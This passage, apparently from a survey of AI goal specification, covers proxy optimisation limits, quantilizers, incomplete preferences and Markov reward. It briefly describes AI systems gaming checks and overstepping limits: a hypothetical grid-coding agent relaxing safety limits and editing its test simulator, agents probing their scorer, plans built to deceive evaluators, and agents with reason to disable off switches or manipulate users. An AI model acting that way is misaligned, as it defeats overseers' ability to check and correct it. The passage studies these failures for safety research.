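They also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. If a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, she should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate of gain. In the example, the steepest rate is √5, or 2.24, and θ is 37°, so the threshold is 1.34. The agent gains 2.24 per unit until the hours run out and only 0.71 per unit after that. Under the rule, it stops at the turn, where the true reward is highest on its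 path.

The rule needs a correct upper limit on the angle. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15° would set the threshold at 0.58 and let the agent continue to the end. A limit that is too high can stop the agent too early. If the true reward were 3x + 2y, which is only 7° from the proxy, moving the last hours to x would raise the true reward from 26.7 to 30. A designer who allowed for 37° would stop the agent before that move and lose 11% of the best result.

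In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. They recommend it where avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential. The rule requires people to know in advance how bad the proxy could be. Neth's chill optimisation also stops early, but it instead requires them to notice when things are getting worse.

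### Which distance to limit

The KL penalty used for chatbots compares the probabilities of single actions. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that designers should limit a different measure of distance. They define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. In a traffic simulation, the base policy is ordinary driving and the proxy is average speed, which is usually higher when journeys are shorter. But an agent controlling some of the cars learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

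Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and let G be the gain in the proxy, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how unusual the new behaviour is. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If r is 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by 2 with an average ratio of 5 has a χ² of 4, so its true gain is at least 1.25 × (2 − 0.6 × 2) = 1. A policy that raises the proxy by 3 with an average ratio of 26 has a χ² of 25, so its true gain is only guaranteed to be at least 1.25 × (3 − 0.6 × 5) = 0. The second policy may still be better, but the correlation doesn't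 guarantee it.

This χ² distance differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. It penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. A thousandfold increase in frequency counts as 999 under χ², but as log 1,000, or 6.9, under KL. It also covers the situations an agent reaches, not just its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its individual actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

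The table gives the true reward in four of the tests (higher is better). In this set-up, chatbot answers don't involve a sequence of situations, so the two ways of comparing behaviour are equivalent for them.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without any limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
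| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not trained |

In every case, maximising the proxy without a limit did worse than the base policy, and using the χ² penalty did better. These are strong results for the procedure test, since the proxy stayed the same throughout. But each figure uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer who could not measure the true reward would have to guess. The pandemic result also remains far below what the true reward makes possible. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they found that it too could be exploited under enough optimisation pressure.

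### When a small distance allows a large failure

A limit on KL divergence from the original model can fail completely if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and doing no better than that model on the true goal.

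Suppose the original model's chance of getting a proxy score above t is 1/t², and that these extreme scores are all errors. Its chance of scoring above 1,000 is one in a million. A new policy gives answers that score above 1,000 one time in 100 and otherwise behaves as before. These answers add at least 10 to its average score, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. If the policy instead gives answers that score above a million one time in 100,000, it gains as much with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. If scores followed a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by no more than 0.4 standard deviations.

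Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. To check for light tails, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in practice are probably not independent of true value and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

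The theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist. Training might not find them, and putting an upper limit on the reward rules them out. Still, a small KL divergence is not by itself evidence that a system is safe.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more direct limit in 2016. Her quantilizer, which attracted Demski for use with an uncertain goal, works as follows:

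1. The designer chooses a base distribution over plans that she considers reasonably safe, such as what a careful person might do.
2. She chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1.
3. The machine ranks the plans by its proxy and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q under the base distribution.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the exact definition, which also divides the probability fairly when several plans tie at the cut-off. If q is 1, the machine follows the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it comes close to picking the highest-ranked plan.

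The guarantee follows from the last step. A plan with base probability P has probability P/q if the machine keeps it and 0 if it does not, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If each plan has a hidden harm of zero or more, the expected harm is the sum of each plan's harm times its probability, so it can't exceed 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful or whether the proxy favours them.

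Suppose a careful person would be equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans. The plans' benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the proxy ranks them correctly by benefit. But the highest-ranked plan also does damage of 1,000, which the proxy does not measure.

| q | Average benefit | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected damage | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.1% | 1 | 49 |
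| 0.5 | 75 | 0.2% | 2 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1% | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 (the maximum) | 100 | 100% | 1,000 | −900 |

The failure passes the procedure test because, with the same proxy, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 gets most of the available benefit, while a maximiser chooses the disaster. The best value of q in this example is about 0.14, but finding it requires knowing how much damage the base distribution contains. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

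A quantilizer would also prevent the extreme case that Kwa and colleagues describe. Their policy can make a one-in-a-million answer 10,000 times as likely while adding very little KL divergence, whereas a quantilizer with q at 0.1 can make it at most 10 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It draws only n answers, so it can make an answer at most n times as likely.

A quantilizer can limit damage without bringing any benefit. If errors have a heavy enough tail, a quantilizer with a very small q may do no better than the base distribution, as with the strictest selection in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law example.

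### What a quantilizer loses

The guarantee offers little protection if the base distribution is itself unsafe. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing randomly from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions come from. If the harmful plan did damage of 100,000 instead of 1,000, picking any of the 1,000 plans at random would lose 50 on average, and every smaller value of q would do worse. A base distribution copied from human behaviour may be safe for people's usual tasks but dangerous in a new job, where their habits no longer fit.

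The risk also depends on how the designer divides up the decisions. If a machine quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, with q at 0.1, each step can become up to ten times as likely, so a harmful sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once limits the increase to a factor of ten, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

A quantilizer also can't do much that is new. If a careful person would think of a brilliant cure one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will propose it at most one time in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the useful part. A competitor who doesn't limit optimisation may also get better results for as long as nothing goes wrong.

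The same paper discusses training an agent only on rewards for results within a short period, which gives it less incentive to develop schemes whose benefits come later. The paper cites experiments in which this restriction, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approves of each step, prevented language model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps. Restricting one kind of optimisation may sacrifice less performance than restricting all of it, provided that the designer knows which kind is dangerous.

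### Searching for plans that an evaluator rates highly

Turner objects to building agents that search for plans an evaluator rates highly, whether the evaluator is a person, a reward model or a written function. Such an agent has a reason to find plans that the evaluator misjudges, because a plan that deceives the evaluator can get a higher rating than any honest plan. A wider search is more likely to find one. The evaluator must then be reliable about everything the agent can think of, and become more reliable as the agent becomes more capable. On this view, developers should try to produce agents that care about the result itself, because such agents would have no reason to look for plans that fool an evaluator.

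Kwa and colleagues ran a simple search of this kind, using a program that adjusts a text piece by piece to raise its score from a reward model. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot would essentially never write it. The high scores the search found for unnatural texts were not enormous, however, and an ordinary search for the chatbot's better answers would have raised the average score more for the same KL divergence.

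A defender of evaluators can reply that any agent that compares plans has to rate them somehow. A woman choosing a holiday imagines several and takes the one that seems best. She could be wrong, but she rarely makes a bad mistake, because she considers a few ordinary holidays rather than every description that might appeal to her. If this explanation is right, the danger comes from the breadth of the search, and limiting the search may be enough to avoid it. Turner's alternative also needs a training method that reliably makes an agent care about the right result. A correct reward does not ensure this, since the CoinRun agents had one and still learned to run to the wall.

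How serious the objection is depends on whether the agent can model its evaluator. Gao and colleagues did not expect their language models to be powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were trying to find out how their scorer worked, so developers can no longer assume that agents won't try this.

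### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that any agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes needs some limit on its capability. They try to show that making such a goal safe for a sufficiently capable agent would require people to supply an impossible amount of information.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent knows how the world works and picks the policy that maximises a proxy reward, which people fix before it acts. The researchers compare this agent with two baselines. The first is an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the world or about what people want. It is useless but fairly harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained control program falls over and lies still. The second is a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary goal. The researchers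 expect it to do far worse, because it would rearrange the world in ways unrelated to what people need. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V that lies between the two baselines.

They illustrate this with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. It is rewarded for reducing power cuts and for writing code that passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. This may lead to a blackout that an incompetent agent could not have caused.

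The theorem gives a minimum for the information that the proxy must contain about people's true preferences if the agent is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(V, b).

The baseline term b is the average value of maximising an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability, a, is the highest probability, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and b:

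D(V, b) = V × log(V/b) + (1 − V) × log((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

If V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, then D, using base-2 logarithms, is 0.5 × log 50 + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is less than a third of a megabyte, and developers routinely supply far more.

The claim that the amount of information is prohibitive therefore depends on much smaller values of a or b. Reducing b to one in a million raises D only to about 9 bits. With b at 0.01, a would have to be about one in 3.4 trillion for D to reach one terabyte. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, because an outcome includes every future request, data file and log entry, and that people would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices were impossible. But writing out an outcome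 in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long its description. D reaches terabytes only if the share of safe outcomes is almost unimaginably small.

Attainability could well be that small, since nobody can bring about one exact sequence of requests and log entries. To get from this to a need for information, the theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. The agent could then learn that one blackout is bad without learning anything about a blackout that starts a second later. The theorem also assumes that what is possible in the world gives no evidence about what people value. This too is doubtful, because people have already built much of the world to suit themselves.

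Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption about separate outcomes by sorting outcomes into independent groups, with every outcome in a group having the same value. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If they are attainable only together, the group's attainability is also one in a million and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. The result depends heavily on how far preferences generalise and how possibilities cluster. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

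Their theorem on limited capability needs weaker assumptions. It concerns an agent that balances its proxy score against KL divergence from the best uninformed policies, with a number λ setting the optimisation pressure. However little information people can supply, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than any uninformed policy at some λ above zero. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

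When λ is zero, the agent picks one of these policies at random. A small increase in λ makes policies with a high proxy score slightly more likely. True value then changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value among those policies. If the covariance is positive, a little optimisation raises true value, which matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. A designer cannot use it to work out whether her own proxy is suitable or when to stop. Random policies may also achieve no more than a robot lying on the floor, and the guaranteed improvement over them may be slight.

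### Would a rational agent choose these limits?

An agent whose only goal is the proxy has no reason to accept any of these limits, and it may have a reason to remove them, just as it would have a reason to disable an off switch.

An agent that wants the intended goal and knows that its proxy is flawed does not always maximise expected utility by optimising the proxy less hard. Suppose the agent with ten hours knows that the true reward is at an angle of 37° from the proxy but doesn't know on which side. The true reward could be x + 2y or 2.2x − 0.4y, with equal probability.

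| Choice | True reward if it is x + 2y | True reward if it is 2.2x − 0.4y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the turn | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Maximise the proxy | 10 | 22 | 16 |

As in Armstrong's example of errors that cancel out, an expected utility maximiser would maximise the proxy here. The early stopping rule protects against the worst case but lowers the average reward by 2.7. If the rewards in the table are the agent's real utilities, they already include any dislike of risk, and stopping early is a mistake by the standard of expected utility.

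The answer changes when the agent has reason to expect harm from further optimisation. A developer who has measured a curve like those of Gao and colleagues knows that the gold score falls after the peak. If she wants a high gold score, she maximises expected utility by stopping at the peak, and she needs no special principle of restraint.

The random choice in a quantilizer is harder to justify in this way. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose an agent knows that one of the top 100 is harmful and thinks each is equally likely to be that one. Every plan in the group then has an expected damage of 10. The agent does best by picking the highest-ranked plan, which gives 100 − 10 = 90 on average, compared with 85 for a random choice from the group. An expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise, because a random choice can't be better on average than the best option it might select.

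But that calculation depends on the belief that the highest-ranked plan is no more suspicious than the others. If that belief is false and the highest-ranked plan is the harmful one, the result is −900. The quantilizer's expected damage is at most 10 wherever the harmful plan ranks. A designer who doubts she can tell which plans are suspicious may therefore prefer a machine that chooses at random to one that acts on such judgements. She can reach this conclusion by ordinary means-end reasoning about which machine to build. In the same way, the manager in the earlier example did better to keep to a familiar plan than to follow a model with an unknown flaw. But the designer still has to judge that the base distribution is safe, and a rational agent that trusted its own beliefs more than that judgement would not limit itself in the same way.

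## Whether human values form a ranking that could be specified

Quantilizers and the other limits on optimisation all deal with a gap between a proxy and a true goal. In most of the examples so far, the true goal is a function that assigns each outcome a number, such as x + y in Neth's model, and a machine could safely maximise it if somebody managed to write it down. But a person's values may not take that form, in which case there would be no such function to write down, however well she knew her own mind.

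A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This axiom of expected utility theory has drawn doubts since modern decision theory began. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann, two of the field's founders, among those who argued that rationality does not require completeness.

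### A lawyer or a clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any improvement to one would make it the better career. Adding £1,000 a year to the law firm's offer improves the legal career, yet it still doesn't seem better than the career in music.

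Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, give its general form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The same steps show that no utility function can describe a person with these preferences. The function would have to give law and music the same number, because a higher number for either would mean that she preferred it. It would also have to give better-paid law a higher number than law, and therefore a higher number than music, although she does not prefer better-paid law to music.

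### Four explanations of the case

Raz explains this by saying that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparison between them is true.

Chang objects that this conclusion also requires that "better", "worse" and "equally good" be the only ways in which two things can compare. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* describes this as a substantive assumption that philosophers add to the ordinary idea of comparison. She thinks there is a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Her example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. She imagines a line of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that so small a difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable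 one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics dispute the argument, and one has asked whether it repeats the ancient fallacy about heaps, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

John Broome thinks that such cases involve only vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music, worse, or equally good. Broome's main argument relies on a principle about comparisons, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to that principle. But one can doubt the principle and still think that vagueness explains the case. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument named in the title cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

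The last explanation is ignorance. Perhaps one career is better, or the two are equal, but nobody can tell which. If the person thinks that law might be better or worse than music by the equivalent of £50,000 a year, a rise of £1,000 will not end her doubts. She would then be wrong to infer from her hesitation that no ranking exists.

| Explanation | How law compares with music | What a perfect description would contain |
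|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Not better, worse or equal, and in no other way | A ranking with gaps |
| Parity | On a par | A ranking with gaps, in which some pairs are on a par |
| Vagueness | Better, worse or equal, but it is indeterminate which | Several complete rankings, none of them uniquely correct |
| Ignorance | Better, worse or equal, but nobody knows which | One complete ranking |

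Only the last explanation leaves a single correct function. A machine would then be uncertain about a goal that does exist, which is the problem Russell's proposal is meant to solve. The case of the two careers can't show which explanation is right, because a person would hesitate in the same way under all four. Even if there is always a fact about which career is better, the person may have no preference that matches it, and a machine built to follow her preferences would then have no ranking of the two careers to follow.

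### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Some philosophers argue that a rational person would have no such gaps in her preferences, because someone could use them to take her money. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) gives the example of a woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added to either one. She owns the egg, and she knows in advance that a trader will make her two offers.

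1. The trader offers her the album for the egg. She does not prefer the egg, so she may accept.
2. The trader offers her the egg back for the album and $1. She does not prefer the album to the egg less $1, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she has paid $1 for an egg that she could have kept for nothing. But her preferences do not force her to accept either. Thornley adds that she can avoid the loss if she never chooses an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album, and she likes the egg minus $1 less than the egg, so she keeps the album. She never has to act against a preference to follow this rule.

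Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, designs a longer sequence that is meant to force the loss. This version uses the egg and the album.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $1, keeps the egg and trading ends | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She pays $2, keeps the egg and trading ends | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the egg for the album and trading ends | She gets offer 4 |
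| 4 | She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg and pays nothing |

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she has no preference between the egg and the album less $1 and so might choose either. Offer 3 gives her the album for certain. Declining it could leave her with the album less $1 and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so a cautious person would accept. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. For the same reason, she should pay $1 at the start, because declining could leave her with the egg less $2 and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. She pays, although she could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

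The argument assumes that only the options still open to her should affect her choice. Gustafsson treats anything she has already turned down as a sunk cost. Thornley rejects this assumption. A woman who follows his rule knows she would not take the album less $1 at offer 4, since she would have just turned down the album at no charge. She also knows she would not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, so she can safely decline the first offer. Ignoring sunk costs is good advice when looking back would lead someone to choose what she now likes less. Here, looking back only helps her choose between things when she prefers neither, and she loses nothing she cares about by doing it.

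John Wentworth disputes this defence in *Why Not Subagents?*, where he withdraws his earlier claim that an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences and says that such gaps do lead to choices that are worse than an available alternative. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies with proofs that a rule much like Thornley's prevents such losses, even when the agent is uncertain about the outcomes. He also considers whether the rule would slowly make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Once an agent starts towards one of two options it cannot compare, an observer can predict which it will end up with, but that does not mean the agent preferred that option all along. Petersen proves that an agent which did not foresee its later choices fills in none of its gaps if no new options appear, and only a limited number if they do.

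Broome offers a similar defense of people who switch careers. A person who leaves music for a slightly worse job in law, and then leaves law for a slightly worse job in music, ends up worse off than when she began. Broome says that by choosing law over music, she also chose it over any lesser career in music, so she should stay in law unless she disowns the earlier decision.

Even if Gustafsson is right that she ought to fill the gap, his argument doesn't determine whether she should put law or music first. A designer who wanted a complete ranking would have to wait for her to make one, or make it for her.

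### Choosing an option that nothing beats

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. The first requires a person to choose an option that is at least as good as every other. The second requires only that no alternative be better than the one she chooses. The standards agree when her ranking is complete. If she cannot rank some options against each other, there may be no best option, but at least one will meet the second standard as long as the options are finite in number and her ranking has no cycles. Sen calls the second standard maximisation, which is confusing here because the standard doesn't require a function to maximise.

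Incomplete preferences can also have an exact mathematical description. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if one drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected utility functions, rather than a single one, represents the preferences. In the simplest version, a person prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks the first option higher. The table gives an invented example with two functions.

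| Career | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Better-paid law | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Music | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Teaching | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both functions rank better-paid law above law, so she prefers the better-paid option. They disagree about every other pair, so she has no other preferences. She therefore prefers no option to better-paid law, music or teaching.

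Together, the two functions describe her values perfectly and without contradiction, but no single function could. A designer could average them, but a machine that maximised the average would always choose better-paid law, acting on a preference for law over music that she does not have. So if her values are like this, replacing the proxy with the intended goal requires changing either the goal or the maximiser. The designer must fill the gaps in her preferences for her, or the machine must choose by some method other than maximising one function. The goal test and the procedure test can't be separated in such a case.

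Averaging the two functions doesn't wrong her in a single choice, because the machine still picks an option that no other option beats. But if a million people with these values ask the machine for advice, it will advise all of them to go into law, only because of how a designer weighted the two functions.

Sen's second standard permits too much. Suppose a search finds an option worth 100 by the first function and −50 by the second. Nothing in the table beats it, so the standard allows it. A powerful machine would therefore need a further rule for choosing among unbeaten options. It might act only when the result scores higher than the status quo on every function, but it would then miss many improvements.

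Gambles also pose a problem for someone who cannot rank two careers. Caspar Hare compares two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her law for heads and music for tails, with a small bonus either way. The second gives her music for heads and law for tails, with no bonus. The first looks clearly better, since it offers the same odds plus a bonus. Yet however the coin lands, she does not prefer the career and bonus she gets to the career the second bet would have given her. Hare thinks she should take the first bet, but philosophers still disagree about whether she has a reason to.

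In the table, a coin toss between law and music averages 5 on both functions, so she should prefer it to teaching, which is worth 4 on both. But she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that rules this out. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that if a person's gaps cover a wide enough range of options, she must give up either this axiom or independence, though both are plausible.

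### From one person to many

If an AI system serves many people, its designers must also deal with disagreement. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking can meet four conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. How the group ranks X and Y may depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, there must be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's.

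Majority voting shows what can go wrong. Suppose three people must decide what their town should build.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Ben | Park | Clinic | Library |
| Cal | Clinic | Library | Park |

A group of three people prefers a library to a park, a park to a clinic and a clinic to a library, each by two votes to one. The group's preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

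Under Arrow's theorem, groups may still make good decisions, and majority voting may give a consistent ranking if people's views are similar enough. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. If people could measure how strongly each person felt on a common scale, they could add up the results, but many economists doubt that such comparisons between people make sense. The group could also give up completeness and rank X above Y only when everyone does. That rule meets all of Arrow's other conditions but leaves the library, the park and the clinic unranked.

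Ethical theories about future people run into similar results. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment (or why your AGI should not have a utility function)*, Eckersley (2019) uses these results to argue against giving an advanced AI system a single objective. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) summarises the conclusions he wants an objective to avoid.

Suppose a machine's objective is total well-being. Ten billion people with excellent lives worth 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each, have a total of 2 trillion, so the machine should prefer the second world. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Average well-being avoids it but can favor adding a person in agony over adding people with good lives, which is a form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Starting from ten people at 100, adding a hundred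 people at 50 lowers the average to about 55, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 82. More elaborate formulas cannot meet every attractive condition either, because philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of them together.

These theorems show that any complete ranking will sometimes require a choice that most people find appalling. A machine that searches hard for the highest-ranked world may be more likely than a person to reach such a case. The theorems do not prove that people's values lack a complete ranking, since someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and rank every population by its total wellbeing.

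Gaps in the ranking may help block one argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument moves from the happy population to the vast one in many small steps. Each step makes the population much larger and its lives slightly worse, and is supposed to improve the world overall. If two neighbouring populations are merely on a par, the argument fails at that step. But they must stay on a par however much larger the second one grows. Chang admits that this is usually implausible, because if two careers are on a par, a big enough rise in salary would make one of them better. She thinks it may hold for these populations, though.

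### AI systems without a single ranking

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply many of these arguments to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, on which preferences adequately represent human values and AI systems should satisfy them. Their example of a gap is the choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

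They suggest modelling such a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates each option by each of her values separately, such as freedom and security. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking results. A machine that learned only her final choice would miss the first two stages and might wrongly infer that she trades freedom for security at a fixed rate.

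Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see two advantages in AI systems whose preferences have gaps. If a user has not yet formed a preference between careers, such a system could represent her faithfully instead of steering her towards the one it rates highest. It might also be safer. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for each easy request it completes and 4 for each hard one, and maximises the total. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easy things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt a proposal of Thornley's to avoid this, and would have the assistant compare only outcomes in which the user makes the same requests. It would prefer doing two hard tasks well to doing them badly, but would have no preference between two hard tasks and two easy ones.

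A gap in the assistant's preferences removes its reason to manipulate its user, but the assistant might still do so, because an agent with no preference between two outcomes might bring about either. The design therefore needs something more to rule manipulation out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems. They also say that machines with complete preferences could be made safe in other ways, for example by keeping them uncertain about their goal.

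For systems that serve many people, "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate these standards. This would replace adding preferences together, so it avoids the need for one ranking of everything, though people may disagree about the standards as much as they do about outcomes.

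### Who would deny that the single function is missing

Anyone who attributes the gaps to ignorance will say that the right function exists and that people should keep looking for it. Some philosophers reach the same view through language, holding that one of any two things must, as a matter of logic, be at least as good as the other.

Gustafsson accepts that people have gaps in their preferences but thinks that a rational person would not. He adds that completeness requires only a method for ranking any two options when a person compares them, just as a calculator has a method for adding any two numbers without storing every sum. This shows that a limited mind could have complete preferences, but not that anyone's values supply such a method.

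Others define preferences by what people choose. A common defence of completeness is that "People, in the end, make choices", so someone who takes the job in law has ranked it at least as high as music. Thornley answers that having to choose does not show indifference. If she might have chosen either career, and might still choose either after the rise of £1,000, her behaviour fits a gap in her preferences better than indifference. Economists are starting to use data on the choices of large groups to test for such gaps. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, and show how such data can in some cases refute the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. They apply the method to the 2018 elections in Ohio.

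*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a doubt about the other half of the distinction, the perfect description. It argues that people's preferences exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that they form partly through dealing with AI systems. A system that merely satisfies the preferences people express could succeed by shaping those preferences. Chang similarly argues that when two careers are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to stay with it. The woman who could not rank law and music at 20 may firmly prefer law at 30 because she became a lawyer. An exact record of her values at 20 would then be a poor goal for a machine still advising her at 30, especially if she had become a lawyer on its advice.

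## Whether a goal can be written down exactly and applied to the world

Even if a person's values form a complete ranking and she knows what it is, she must still put it into a form that a machine can use. In reinforcement learning, that form is the reward, one number per step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such numbers. If he is right, specifying a goal exactly only requires finding the right numbers.

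### A task that no simple reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examine the hypothesis for Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend only on the machine's present situation and action. They prove that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward.

One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the machine must take a different action in each situation. Suppose a caretaker robot visits the front and back doors in turn, and can lock each door or leave it open. The owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't mind which. Let the reward be *a* for locking the front door, *b* for leaving it open, *c* for locking the back door and *d* for leaving it open.

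| Robot's rule | Reward per round | Acceptable to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front, leave the back open | a + d | Yes |
| Leave the front open, lock the back | b + c | Yes |
| Lock both | a + c | No |
| Leave both open | b + d | No |

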